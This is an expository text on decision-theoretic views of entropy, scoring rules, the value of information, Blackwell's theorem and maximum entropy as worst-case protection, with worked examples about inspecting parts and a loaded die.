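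Dawid and Musio study this sensitivity in estimation. Suppose a surveyor fits a normal density with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres to ten readings. Nine are 1 metre, and the tenth is 10 metres because someone mistyped it. Minimizing log loss puts the mean at 1.9 metres, the average of the readings. Minimizing the quadratic score for densities puts it at 1 metre. Under log loss, a reading's pull on the estimate grows with its distance from the mean. Under the quadratic score, the pull is also multiplied by the density at the reading, which is practically zero for a reading nine metres from the mean. However, when the model is right, estimates from rules other than log loss may use the data less efficiently.

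### Selten's case for the quadratic rule

Selten proved that four axioms single out the quadratic rule, up to scale and a constant. Reordering the outcomes must not change the loss, nor must adding an impossible outcome, and reporting the true distribution must give the lowest expected loss. Log loss meets these three axioms but fails the fourth, *neutrality*, which requires the excess expected loss of reporting $q$ when $p$ is true to equal that of reporting $p$ when $q$ is true. Selten argued that if one of two theories is right and we don't know which, it is only fair to treat both alike.

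For example, suppose one theory gives a fault a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.99. With squared error, the excess loss is 0.240 whichever theory is wrong. With log loss, it is 0.919 bits if the first theory is wrong and 2.329 bits if the second is. Neutrality therefore rules out an extra penalty for unjustified confidence, and that penalty is one of the things people value in log loss. A gambler who acts on 0.99 when the true probability is 0.5 goes broke, while one who makes the opposite error only misses out on large gains.

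McCutcheon attacks the axiom differently. One forecaster gives a probability of 1/2 to an event whose true probability is 1/4. Another gives 1/4 to an independent event whose true probability is 1/2. Their excess Brier scores are equal, at 0.125. If each forecaster adds the correct probability of the other's event, and the forecasts are scored on the four combinations of outcomes, the excess becomes 0.063 for the first and 0.078 for the second, although neither has made a new mistake. Under log loss the excesses stay at 0.189 and 0.208 bits. The example is a good argument against using the Brier score on combined forecasts. It is less damaging to neutrality, because scoring the two events separately avoids the discrepancy.

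The quadratic rule, or Brier score, has one advantage that falls outside the locality theorem, which covers only reports that sum to one. *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy* (2020) points out that the Brier score helps to explain why beliefs should be probabilities. For any set of numbers that breaks the laws of probability, some set that obeys them has a better Brier score whatever happens. The local log score gives no such argument, since assigning 1 to every outcome always gets the best possible score.

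McCutcheon avoids the issue by assuming that people obey the laws of probability, and he would leave the inaccuracy of anyone else undefined. Another repair restores the term $\sum_y q(y)$, which is constant when reports sum to one, so the loss becomes $-\ln q(x)+\sum_y q(y)$. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives $-p(x)/q(x)+1=0$, so $q=p$ is the best report even if the reported numbers may have any positive sum. But this rule is no longer local, so anyone defending it must explain why locality matters only among reports that sum to one.

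### Is the benefit of information logarithmic?

The most basic objection concerns what entropy measures rather than scoring rules. Marschak (1974), in *Entropy, Economics, Physics*, a working paper of the Western Management Science Institute, argues that economists had expected entropy to measure too much. It measures how many symbols an efficient code needs, and so the cost of storing and transmitting information, but not the cost of collecting the information or its benefit to the user.

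Marschak argues that the benefit of information depends on what the user can do. He measures it by the expected gain from perfect information, which equals the cost of uncertainty. For the inspector, that cost differs between fault probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, although Shannon entropy is the same for both. Marschak adds that any symmetric concave function will do if people only want a measure that is symmetric and largest at equal chances. He grants that entropy is additive for independent quantities, but thinks this matters only for the length of messages. Warehousing costs are also additive, but they don't measure how useful the goods are.

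Marschak also says that only entropy has this additivity, which is slightly too strong. The function $2\log\sum_x\sqrt{p(x)}$ is symmetric, concave and additive for independent quantities too, but it does not satisfy Shannon's two-stage rule for quantities that depend on each other.

Additivity matters outside coding too, because the log losses of successive forecasts add up, and so does the logarithmic growth of a gambler's money. The gambler's case also shows that entropy can measure a benefit. If he knew the state of every part in advance, he would double his money each time, a growth rate of 1 bit per bet. With a belief of 0.8, he achieves 0.278 bits. Perfect information would therefore add 0.722 bits of growth per bet, which is the Shannon entropy of his belief.

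Marschak mentions one such case, Good's result that entropy can measure the best incentive for a forecaster, but he describes the conditions as very special. He is right for a firm that scraps or ships one part at a time and pays in euros, because its losses add up instead of compounding and depend on which state is the likely one.

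## Divergence, information gain and the value of an observation

A firm deciding whether to scrap or ship parts can measure the information in an observation by how much it reduces the firm's expected loss, in euros. Firms with different loss functions may then disagree about which of two tests is more informative.

### The extra loss from a wrong belief

Suppose the inspector takes a Bayes action $a_q$ for the belief $q$, but the outcome follows $p$. The *divergence* is the expected loss that this adds to the least possible under $p$:

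$$D_L(p\,\|\,q)=L(p,a_q)-H_L(p).$$

The divergence is never negative, because $H_L(p)$ is the least expected loss. It is zero when $q=p$. If several actions tie for the least expected loss under $q$, the divergence may depend on which one the decision-maker takes.

For example, if the inspector believes the fault probability is 0.5 when it is really 0.8, he ships the part at an expected loss of 3.20 euros instead of scrapping it at 1.20, so the divergence is 2.00 euros. If he believes it is 0.7, he scraps the part anyway and the divergence is zero. In general, if the true probability is $p$, the divergence is $10\,|p-0.6|$ when the believed probability lies on the opposite side of 0.6, and zero when it lies on the same side.

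Under log loss the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the excess over the entropy in the earlier table of wrong reports. For the Brier score, subtracting the entropy from the expected loss of reporting $q$ gives

$$\Big[1-2\sum_x p(x)q(x)+\sum_x q(x)^2\Big]-\Big[1-\sum_x p(x)^2\Big]=\sum_x\big(p(x)-q(x)\big)^2,$$

which is the squared distance between the two lists of probabilities.

| Loss | Acting on 0.5 when 0.8 is right | Acting on 0.8 when 0.5 is right |
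|---|---|---|
| Log (bits) | 0.278 | 0.322 |
| Brier | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Scrap or ship (euros) | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The squared distance is symmetric, but the other two divergences are not. For the firm, shipping a part that is probably faulty is a worse mistake than scrapping one that has an even chance of being sound.

The divergence is the gap at $p$ between the graph of the entropy and its tangent at $q$. Mathematicians call this kind of gap a *Bregman divergence*.

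### When a reading increases uncertainty

The *information gain* from an observation is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. The gain from a single reading can be negative. In the better factory, a "faulty" reading raises the probability of a fault from 0.1 to 0.31, which is closer to even odds, so the entropy rises. The table gives the Shannon entropies in bits.

| Reading | Probability of the reading | Fault probability afterwards | Entropy afterwards | Information gain | Divergence of posterior from prior |
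|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Faulty" | 0.26 | 0.308 | 0.890 | −0.421 | 0.237 |
| "Sound" | 0.74 | 0.027 | 0.179 | 0.290 | 0.058 |
| Average | | 0.100 | 0.364 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

DeGroot argues that no one should regret or discard such an observation, because it shows that the prior may have been misleading. He therefore measures the information in a single observation $d$ by the divergence $D_L(p(\cdot\mid d)\,\|\,p)$, which is how much more expected loss the old action has than the new one under the posterior, and is never negative.

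Frankel and Kamenica point out that, if the losses are in money, this divergence is also the most the inspector could have paid for the reading without regretting it afterwards. At even odds, a "faulty" reading is worth 2.00 euros to him in hindsight, because he scraps a part he would otherwise have shipped. A "sound" reading is worth nothing, because he would have shipped the part anyway.

Under squared error, the hindsight value of an observation is the squared change in the mean. If the surveyor's instrument reads exactly the depth she expected, the reading has no value in hindsight because her best guess stays the same, even though her standard deviation falls from 0.2 to 0.1 metres. The information gain, measured as the reduction in variance, is 0.03 square metres whatever the instrument reads.

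DeGroot also uses hindsight values to check whether a model is reasonable. If the surveyor's prior and her model of the instrument are right, the squared change in her mean should average 0.03 square metres, and the mean should move by more than half a metre only about four times in a thousand. A move that large suggests that the prior or the instrument model is wrong.

### The average over possible readings

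When the inspector is deciding whether to run a test, he does not yet know the reading. He needs the *expected information gain*,

$$G_L=H_L(p)-\sum_d p(d)\,H_L\big(p(\cdot\mid d)\big).$$

This is never negative. The posteriors average to the prior, $\sum_d p(d)\,p(x\mid d)=p(x)$, and $H_L$ is concave, so by Jensen's inequality

$$\sum_d p(d)\,H_L\big(p(\cdot\mid d)\big)\ \le\ H_L\Big(\sum_d p(d)\,p(\cdot\mid d)\Big)=H_L(p).$$

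The expected information gain is also the *expected value of sample information*, the amount by which seeing the observation first lowers a decision-maker's expected loss. The inspector's least expected loss without the reading is $H_L(p)$. If he sees the reading first, he can take a Bayes action for each posterior, so his average loss is the sum in the definition of $G_L$. At even odds the test lowers his expected loss from 2.00 to 1.00 euros, so he should pay up to one euro for it. In the better factory he should pay nothing, because he ships the part after either reading.

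The average hindsight value is the same number. The expected loss of the old action $a_p$ is linear in the belief, so its average over the posteriors is its expected loss under the prior, and

$$\sum_d p(d)\big[L(p(\cdot\mid d),a_p)-H_L(p(\cdot\mid d))\big]=H_L(p)-\sum_d p(d)\,H_L\big(p(\cdot\mid d)\big).$$

This is why the last two columns of the table have the same average, although they disagree about each reading.

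For log loss, the average divergence is

$$\sum_d p(d)\sum_x p(x\mid d)\log\frac{p(x\mid d)}{p(x)}=\sum_{x,d}p(x,d)\log\frac{p(x,d)}{p(x)\,p(d)}.$$

This is Shannon's *mutual information*, so mutual information is the value of an observation to someone who must report a distribution under log loss. For the 80% test with even prior odds, it is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. It is also the rate at which the gambler's money grows when he uses the test and reinvests at even betting odds, since without a reading his money does not grow.

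### Experiments for someone who only has to report

In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), Lindley proposed this quantity for comparing experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". As Gureckis Lab's *A Note About Negative Information* (2021) explains, he subtracted the uncertainty after a result from the uncertainty before it, then averaged over the possible results. The note suggests that this averaging is why some authors use "information gain" for the average and others use it for a single result.

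In 1979, Bernardo showed that Lindley's purpose can be treated as a decision after all. Suppose a scientist must choose which doses of a drug to test, and will afterwards report a distribution for some property of the drug. If her utility is strictly proper, smooth and local, it has the form $A\log q(x)+B(x)$, with $A$ positive. After data $d$, the best report is the posterior, and its expected utility is

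$$-A\,H\big(p(\cdot\mid d)\big)+\sum_x p(x\mid d)\,B(x).$$

Without any data, the best report is the prior, with expected utility $-A\,H(p)+\sum_x p(x)B(x)$. The terms in $B$ depend only on the outcome, so they cancel once we average over the data. The experiment therefore raises expected utility by

$$A\Big[H(p)-\sum_d p(d)\,H\big(p(\cdot\mid d)\big)\Big],$$

which is $A$ times Lindley's measure. Whatever $A$ and $B$ are, the experiment with the highest expected information gain also has the highest expected utility. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, describe Lindley's measure in these terms, as the expected value of a logarithmic utility for reporting a distribution.

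Bernardo's argument succeeds for comparing experiments that cost the same, if the scientist accepts locality. If one design costs more than another, she also needs to know $A$, the value of each bit of information. A scientist who prefers the Brier score to log loss may choose a different experiment, even though honest reporting is optimal under both.

### Which of Shannon's rules hold for every loss?

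Some familiar properties of mutual information do not depend on the logarithm. Gottwald and Braun show that, for any loss, the expected information gain is never negative and is zero when the observation is independent of the outcome. Entropy also divides into the part that an observation removes and the part that remains. Dawid and Musio add that if the loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, the gain is zero only when the two are independent. The scrap-or-ship problem lacks this last property, because in the better factory the reading is related to the state of the part but has no value to the inspector.

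Symmetry, however, generally fails for losses other than log loss. Mutual information is the same whether the inspector uses the reading to predict the part's state or the state to predict the reading. In the better factory, the reading reduces his entropy about the state from 0.469 to 0.364 bits, and learning the state would reduce his entropy about the reading from 0.827 to 0.722 bits, a reduction of 0.105 bits in both cases. With squared error, the reading lowers the variance of the state by 0.015, while the state lowers the variance of the reading by 0.032. The reverse comparison doesn't make sense for the decision to scrap or ship, because the firm has no losses that depend on guessing a reading.

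Shannon's two-stage rule, often called the chain rule, is easy to confuse with a weaker rule that every loss satisfies. DeGroot proves that the expected information in two successive observations is the expected information in the first plus the average further information in the second. Suppose the inspector, starting from even odds, runs the 80% test twice with independent errors. The first reading lowers his expected loss from 2.00 to 1.00 euros and the second lowers it to 0.84, so the two are worth 1.00 + 0.16 = 1.16 euros. The proof only requires the expected loss after the first observation to cancel when the two reductions are added. DeGroot remarks that the literature, including Lindley, had wrongly described this additivity as special to the logarithmic measure.

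The chain rule requires more, because each stage is a separate question with its own loss. In the earlier example, a part may be cracked, warped or sound, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

| Quantity | Shannon entropy (bits) | Brier entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked, warped or sound | 1.522 | 0.64 |
| Average left after learning whether the part is faulty | 0.800 | 0.40 |
| Reduction from learning whether it is faulty | 0.722 | 0.24 |
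| Faulty or sound, as a separate question | 0.722 | 0.32 |

DeGroot's rule concerns the first three rows, where the inspector reports on all three states throughout. It holds for both losses because the reduction and the remainder add up to the original entropy. Shannon's rule also requires the last two rows to agree, which they do for log loss but not for the Brier score. Under the Brier score, treating the two stages as separate questions gives a total of 0.32 + 0.40 = 0.72 instead of 0.64.

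### Two tests, neither better for everyone

Suppose the firm can buy one of two tests for a part whose two possible states are equally likely. Test A is the test already discussed, which is right 80% of the time. Test B reveals the true state half the time and otherwise gives no result, and whether it gives a result does not depend on the part's state.

After test A, the fault probability is either 0.2 or 0.8. After test B, it is 0 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/4, and still 0.5 with probability 1/2. The average entropy remaining after test B is therefore half the entropy at even odds, for any loss that is zero for someone who knows the state.

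| Loss | Before any test | Average after A | Average after B | Better test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log (bits) | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0.500 | B |
| Squared error | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0.125 | B |
| Zero-one | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.250 | A |
| Scrap or ship (euros) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Neither |

Test A is better for someone who has to name the state, because they are wrong only a fifth of the time. With test B, they are right whenever it gives a result but have to guess when it doesn't, so they are wrong a quarter of the time. Under log loss, test B is better because certainty is worth much more than a probability of 0.8.

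The decision thresholds from the section on scoring rules explain the reversal. In the problem with threshold $c$, scrapping a sound part gives a loss of $c$ and shipping a faulty one gives a loss of $1-c$. After test A, the average loss is 0.1 for any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8. After test B, it is a quarter of the smaller of $c$ and $1-c$. Test A is therefore better for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, and test B is better below 0.4 or above 0.6. The inspector has no preference because his threshold is 0.6.

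When one mistake costs much more than the other, a reading that is right 80% of the time may not be strong enough evidence to change the decision, but one that is certain to be right always is. Log loss gives a lot of weight to such decisions, while zero-one loss uses only the threshold of one half.

Two strictly proper rules can also rank the tests differently. If test A were right 87% of the time, it would leave an average squared error of 0.113 and an average entropy of 0.557 bits, compared with 0.125 and 0.5 bits after test B. A scientist scored by squared error would choose test A, and one who followed Lindley's measure would choose test B. Without locality or some other reason to prefer the logarithm, Bernardo's argument cannot settle which of them is right.

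### Blackwell's theorem

Sometimes one test is at least as good as another for every decision. The surveyor can choose between two instruments whose errors are normal, with standard deviations of 5 and 10 centimetres. She can imitate the less precise instrument by adding independent normal noise, with a standard deviation of about 8.7 centimetres, to each reading from the more precise one. She can therefore do anything with the more precise instrument that she could do with the other.

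The added noise is an example of *garbling*. A garbling replaces each reading $d$ with a new reading $e$, drawn with a probability $g(e\mid d)$ that does not depend on the outcome. If the original test gives $d$ with probability $p(d\mid x)$, the garbled test gives $e$ with probability

$$\sum_d g(e\mid d)\,p(d\mid x).$$

The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that garbling is the only way for one test to be at least as good as another for everyone. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* presents the result as the equivalence of three conditions, here for finitely many outcomes:

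1. For every decision problem, a person can do at least as well with the first test as with the second.
2. The second test is a garbling of the first.
3. Every concave measure of uncertainty is, on average, at least as low after the first test as after the second, whatever the prior.

The surveyor's imitation shows why the second condition implies the first. The converse is harder to prove. Suppose no garbling of the first test reproduces the second. We can describe a test by a table of the probability of each reading in each state. All garblings of the first test that use the second test's readings have tables that together form a closed convex set. The second test's table lies outside this set, so a hyperplane separates the two.

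The coefficients of this hyperplane assign a number to each pair of reading and state. These numbers can serve as the losses in a decision problem that has one action for each reading of the second test, with signs chosen so that the second test's table has the lower total. Every strategy based on the first test is a garbling of that test, so someone who thinks all states equally likely has a lower expected loss by taking the action corresponding to the second test's reading than by using any such strategy. The second test is therefore better for at least one decision.

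For tests A and B, naming the state is such a decision. One could try to imitate test A with test B by reporting test B's answer when it gives one and tossing a coin when it does not. This is right 75% of the time, and no other rule does better, so it cannot match test A's 80%. Test B cannot be imitated with test A either, because test A never rules out either state and garbling its readings cannot produce certainty. Since neither test is a garbling of the other, each is better for some decisions.

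If test A were right only 75% of the time, it would be the coin-toss version of test B. Nobody would then have a reason to prefer it to test B, although someone who had to name the state would be indifferent between the two. Test A would leave 0.811 bits of Shannon entropy, compared with 0.5 after test B, and the inspector would expect to lose 1.25 euros instead of 1.00.

DeGroot shows that a test can be better for every decision without being informative more often. Test B leaves the inspector's belief unchanged half the time, while its coin-toss version always changes it, so he would choose the worse test if he judged them by how often they changed his belief.

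Many pairs of tests are like A and B, so Blackwell's ordering often gives no ranking. For experiments that measure several unknown quantities with normal errors of known size, Ginebra cites a theorem by Hansen and Torgersen that gives the exact condition for a ranking. In the usual case, where both experiments can estimate all the unknowns, one experiment is at least as good as the other for every decision if and only if it estimates every weighted sum of the unknowns at least as precisely.

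If one test ranks at least as high as another in Blackwell's ordering, it has at least as much mutual information, by the data processing inequality. But a test with more mutual information need not be better for every decision, as test B shows.

### Measures of information that come from a decision

Someone might also start from a formula for the information in a piece of news and ask whether any decision lies behind it. Frankel and Kamenica answer this for finitely many outcomes. Let $d(p,q)$ be the amount of information in news that moves a belief from $q$ to $p$. It is the hindsight value of the news in some decision problem exactly when it satisfies three axioms:

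1. *Null-information*: news that does not change the belief contains no information.
2. *Positivity*: no news contains a negative amount of information.
3. *Order-invariance*: the expected total information from two observations does not depend on the order in which they arrive.

Positivity rules out the drop in entropy as a measure of a single piece of news, because some readings raise entropy, as the "faulty" one does in the better factory. Order-invariance concerns averages, so a particular reading may contribute different amounts in different orders. Under log loss, an inspector who starts at even odds expects 0.278 bits from test A and then 0.361 from test B, or 0.5 bits from B and then 0.139 from A. The total is 0.639 bits in either order, provided that the tests' errors are independent.

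Any measure that comes from a decision must satisfy order-invariance, because its average equals the average drop in that decision's entropy. The average total over two observations is therefore the initial entropy minus the average final entropy, whichever observation comes first. To prove the converse, Frankel and Kamenica construct a decision problem from the measure, in which the action is a report $q$. The loss when $x$ occurs is $d(\delta_x,q)$, the amount of information that learning $x$ would give someone who believed the report. This loss is $-\log q(x)$ when $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the Brier score when $d$ is the squared distance.

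Their axioms rule out the obvious idea of measuring information by how far the belief moves. Suppose the measure is the absolute change in the fault probability. Learning the truth from even odds moves it by 0.5. If the inspector sees test A's reading first, his belief moves by 0.3, and then by 0.2 if the reading was right or 0.8 if it was wrong. The average total is

$$0.3+0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8=0.62.$$

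The test adds nothing for someone who already knows the truth, so the total change depends on which is learned first. If the changes are squared, the expected total is the same in either order. Learning the test result first gives 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.25, and learning the truth first gives 0.5² = 0.25.

No other metric works either. A metric is a measure of distance that is the same in both directions and positive between different points, and under which no detour is shorter than the direct route. If the inspector runs the 80% test twice, he may get "faulty" and then "sound", which returns him to even odds. His belief has then moved a positive distance but ended where it started. No other path is shorter than the direct route, so on average two separate readings always contain more "information" than the same two readings seen together, which violates order-invariance.

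The failure matters in practice if the firm pays a laboratory for information. Suppose it pays one euro times the absolute change in the fault probability. A laboratory that can establish the truth would earn 0.50 euros by reporting it immediately, but 0.62 on average by first releasing a reading that is right 80% of the time. Frankel and Kamenica prove that, among payments that are never negative and are zero when beliefs do not change, a scheme never rewards delay if and only if it satisfies the three axioms. Under such a scheme, the laboratory earns the same on average whether or not it delays. A scheme that sometimes paid more on average for reporting early would reward delay in other cases.

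The matching result for uncertainty is the earlier theorem that a measure comes from some decision problem exactly when it is concave and zero at certainty. Frankel and Kamenica also show when a measure of information $d$ and a measure of uncertainty $H$ that each pass their test belong to the same decision. They do so exactly when the expected information in every observation equals the expected drop in uncertainty, and then

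$$H(q)=\sum_x q(x)\,d(\delta_x,q).$$

Uncertainty is the average amount of information gained by learning the truth. Each measure of uncertainty has its own matching measure of information, which is unique except for choices about how to break ties. Shannon entropy goes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and variance with the squared change in the mean, and one cannot mix the pairs.

The pairing gives a test of whether people update their beliefs properly. The economists Augenblick and Rabin developed this test for squared changes in probability. If a forecaster starts at even odds and follows Bayes' rule until she learns the truth, the squared changes in her probability should add up to 0.25 on average. A much larger average over many forecasts suggests that she overreacts to news.

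The divergence also helps in estimating the value of a test from a small sample. Suppose three inspectors in the better factory each test a part, and two get a "faulty" reading. The average drop in their Shannon entropy is −0.184 bits, even though the quantity being estimated cannot be negative. The average divergence from the prior is 0.177 bits, and the true value is 0.105 bits. Both estimates are right on average over many samples, but only the divergence is guaranteed not to be negative.

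Ginebra requires less of a measure of the information in an experiment than Frankel and Kamenica do. His definition relies mainly on Blackwell's ordering and does not require a prior or a decision problem, so it admits measures that are not always the uncertainty in the prior minus the expected uncertainty in the posterior. This is useful for comparing designs without stating a prior, but such a measure may not show how much the experiment would improve any particular decision.

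These measures all describe the benefit of information, but economists who study limited attention often use the expected drop in Shannon entropy as the cost of acquiring information. Frankel and Kamenica see no reason why a measure of cost should satisfy their conditions, since the effort of running a test does not have to depend on what anyone will do with the result.

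## Maximum entropy as protection against the worst case

So far the decision-maker has held one definite belief. Suppose instead that a forecaster has to report a distribution for the next roll of a loaded die, and knows only that its rolls average 4.5 in the long run, compared with 3.5 for a fair die. Many distributions have this average. The die might show 4 and 5 equally often, or it might show 1 with probability 0.3 and 6 with probability 0.7. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of all distributions that average 4.5. Under log loss, the expected loss of a report depends on which member of $\Gamma$ is true, so the forecaster can't simply minimize it.

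The *maximum entropy principle*, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957, is to pick the distribution in $\Gamma$ with the largest Shannon entropy and act on it. The usual argument for it is that any other choice assumes something the forecaster does not know. Another is that almost all long sequences of rolls that average 4.5 have frequencies close to the maximum entropy distribution. But the second argument treats every sequence as equally likely, which suits a fair die that happened to roll high better than a loaded one.

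A rival rule chooses the report that minimizes the largest expected loss under any distribution in $\Gamma$. Grünwald and Dawid call such an action *robust Bayes* and describe the rule as a compromise between Bayesian and frequentist decision theory. It averages over outcomes within each distribution but takes the worst case across distributions.

### A game against Nature

The two rules correspond to two versions of a game. Nature picks a distribution $p$ from $\Gamma$, the forecaster picks any report $q$, and the forecaster loses $L(p,q)$. If the forecaster sees $p$ before reporting, the best report is $p$ itself and the loss is $H(p)$. Nature therefore does most damage by choosing the distribution with maximum entropy. If Nature sees $q$ first, the forecaster should choose the report with the smallest worst case. Moving second can only help the forecaster, so

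$$\sup_{p\in\Gamma}H(p)=\sup_{p\in\Gamma}\inf_q L(p,q)\ \le\ \inf_q\sup_{p\in\Gamma}L(p,q).$$

In *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, Topsøe (1979) studied this game with code lengths as the losses. An observer chooses a code, and nature chooses a distribution consistent with what the observer knows about a physical system. He proved that the two sides are equal if the outcomes are countable, the set of these distributions is *convex* (it contains every mixture of its members) and their entropies have a finite upper limit. The observer then has exactly one best code.

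If $\Gamma$ is also closed, meaning that it contains its limits, then under very general conditions the best report is the maximum entropy distribution $p^*$ in $\Gamma$. If $\Gamma$ is not closed, it may have no maximum entropy distribution. For example, if an inspector knows only that the probability of a fault is below 0.5, the possible entropies approach 1 bit without reaching it. His best report is still 0.5, which lies just outside the set.

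The set's convexity matters more. Suppose a part comes from one of two suppliers, whose fault rates are 0.1 and 0.9, and the inspector doesn't know which. Both distributions have an entropy of 0.469 bits, so an inspector who could see Nature's choice would have an expected loss of only that much. If he has to report first, he does best to report 0.5, and he loses 1 bit in either case. The two losses become equal once Nature may also mix the suppliers, because the set then includes a fault probability of 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit.

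Harremoës and Topsøe (2001) regard the equilibrium of this game as more basic than the maximum entropy principle, which concerns only distributions and leaves out the observer.

### The proof for a known average

A set defined by a known average is convex, since mixing two distributions that average 4.5 gives another that does. For such sets the proof is short. Let $t(x)$ be the quantity whose average $\tau$ the forecaster knows. For the die, $t(x)=x$ and $\tau=4.5$. Suppose that $\Gamma$ contains a distribution of the exponential form

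$$p^*(x)=e^{-\alpha-\beta t(x)}.$$

With finitely many outcomes, it does whenever $\tau$ lies strictly between the smallest and largest values of $t$. Changing $\beta$ moves the average continuously across that range, and $\alpha$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

The log loss of reporting $p^*$, in nats, is $\alpha+\beta t(x)$. Every distribution in $\Gamma$ gives $t$ the same average, so for every $p$ in $\Gamma$

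$$L(p,p^*)=\alpha+\beta\tau=H(p^*).$$

The last equality holds because $p^*$ is itself in $\Gamma$. Grünwald and Dawid call a report with this property an *equalizer rule*. Both results follow from it. First, no report has a lower expected loss under $p$ than $p$ itself, so

$$H(p)\le L(p,p^*)=H(p^*),$$

and $p^*$ has the largest entropy in $\Gamma$. Second, for any other report $q$,

$$\sup_{p\in\Gamma}L(p,q)\ \ge\ L(p^*,q)\ >\ H(p^*)=\sup_{p\in\Gamma}L(p,p^*),$$

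so every other report has a worse worst case. The strict inequality holds because $p^*$ is the only best report for someone who believes $p^*$.

### A die that averages 4.5

In the exponential form, each face of the die is more probable than the one before by the same factor. An average of 4.5 requires a factor of about 1.449.

| Face | Probability | Log loss if it comes up (bits) |
|---|---|---|
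| 1 | 0.054 | 4.20 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 3.13 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 2.60 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 2.06 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 1.52 |

The entropy is 2.328 bits, or 1.614 nats, compared with 2.585 bits for a fair die. The losses fall by about 0.535 bits from each face to the next. If the die shows only 4 and 5, equally often, the expected loss is the average of 2.60 and 2.06, which is 2.33. If it shows 1 with probability 0.3 and 6 with probability 0.7, the expected loss is $0.3\times4.20+0.7\times1.52$, which is also 2.33. These two distributions have entropies of 1 and 0.881 bits, so a forecaster who knew which was true could achieve a much lower expected loss.

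The uniform report is also an equalizer rule, but its loss is always 2.585 bits. Topsøe showed that the worst-case expected loss of any report $q$ is at least the maximum entropy plus $D(p^*\,\|\,q)$. The uniform report meets this bound exactly, with a divergence of 0.257 bits.

The argument also works for densities. Suppose a surveyor knows only that her instrument's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The expected log loss of a normal report depends only on the mean and variance of the true distribution, as with the form that accepted only normal densities. The standard normal density is therefore an equalizer rule and her best report. Its expected loss is 1.42 nats even if every error is exactly 1 centimetre too high or too low. Grünwald and Dawid point out that the worst case depends on which version of the density she reports. Halving the density at just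 those two points would leave the distribution unchanged but raise her expected loss by $\ln2$ if all errors fell there.

### Other losses

Grünwald and Dawid extended the result from log loss to general decision problems, with generalized entropy in place of Shannon's. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, the losses are bounded, and $\Gamma$ is closed and convex. Then some distribution $p^*$ in $\Gamma$ has the largest generalized entropy, and this entropy equals the smallest worst-case expected loss that the decision-maker can reach or approach, choosing at random if necessary. Each action or random choice among actions gives a list of expected losses, one per outcome. To guarantee an action that reaches the smallest worst-case loss, they also require the set of these lists to be closed, as it always is when there are finitely many actions. There is then a robust action that is also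 a Bayes action under $p^*$.

The result needs stronger conditions when there are infinitely many outcomes. One theorem requires losses that are bounded above and satisfy a form of continuity in the outcome, and a set $\Gamma$ of distributions in which probability cannot escape to infinity. It doesn't cover log loss, which has no upper bound, so separate theorems cover such cases.

For a known average, the equalizer argument needs only an action whose loss is linear in $t(x)$ and which is a Bayes action for some member of $\Gamma$. Under the Brier score, this makes the probabilities linear in the face value. At an average of 4.5, they rise from 0.024 for a one to 0.310 for a six, in equal steps of 0.057. So two forecasters with the same information should report different distributions if they are scored by different rules. The Brier forecaster's worst-case log loss is 2.80 bits, compared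 with 2.33 for the distribution that maximizes Shannon entropy, because the Brier forecaster gives a one a probability of only 0.024.

The linear formula also fails for extreme averages. If the average is above about 4.67, the formula gives rolling a one a negative probability, so the best Brier report assigns that face zero. The expected score then varies over $\Gamma$ but never exceeds the maximum entropy.

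### When the best action is random

Choosing at random never lowers the expected loss under a single belief, but it can greatly lower the worst-case expected loss. Suppose an inspector has to name the state of a part and has no idea how probable a fault is. Under zero-one loss, naming either "faulty" or "sound" has a worst-case expected loss of 1, since the part may be in the other state. If he tosses a fair coin, his expected loss is 0.5 whatever the fault probability. This equals the maximum entropy for zero-one loss, reached at even odds. The result requires that the state of the part not depend on how the coin lands.

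The same holds when he chooses between scrapping and shipping a part. He can lose 6 euros if he always scraps and 4 euros if he always ships. If he scraps with probability 0.4, his expected loss is 2.40 euros whether the part is faulty or sound, which equals the maximum of his entropy curve.

At even odds every way of naming the state is a Bayes action, so finding the maximum entropy distribution doesn't tell him to toss a fair coin. Grünwald and Dawid stress that with zero-one loss one has to pick the right Bayes action. The die shows how much care this can take:

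| Face | Maximum entropy distribution for zero-one loss | Robust probability of guessing the face |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Someone who believed the middle column would expect to do equally well guessing any face from 3 to 6. But someone who always guesses 6 will always be wrong if the die shows only 4 and 5, and guessing the four faces equally often is right only 17.5% of the time if the die shows only 1 and 6. The last column gives each face $x$ a probability of at least $0.1(x-2)$, so guessing with those probabilities is right at least $0.1\times(4.5-2)=25\%$ of the time under every distribution with mean 4.5.

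### Predicting labels from examples

Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, applied this theory to predicting a label from a list of features, such as whether a patient has a disease from test results. They considered every joint distribution of features and label that has the same feature distribution as the training data and matches the data's average products of features and label, exactly or within a tolerance. They derived the rule that minimizes the worst-case loss over this set by maximizing the *conditional entropy*, the expected loss that remains once the features are known.

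Log loss leads to logistic regression, as earlier authors had found, and squared error leads to ordinary linear regression. Allowing a tolerance adds a penalty on large coefficients, as in ridge regression and the lasso. The theory therefore explains these familiar methods as protection against a particular set of distributions.

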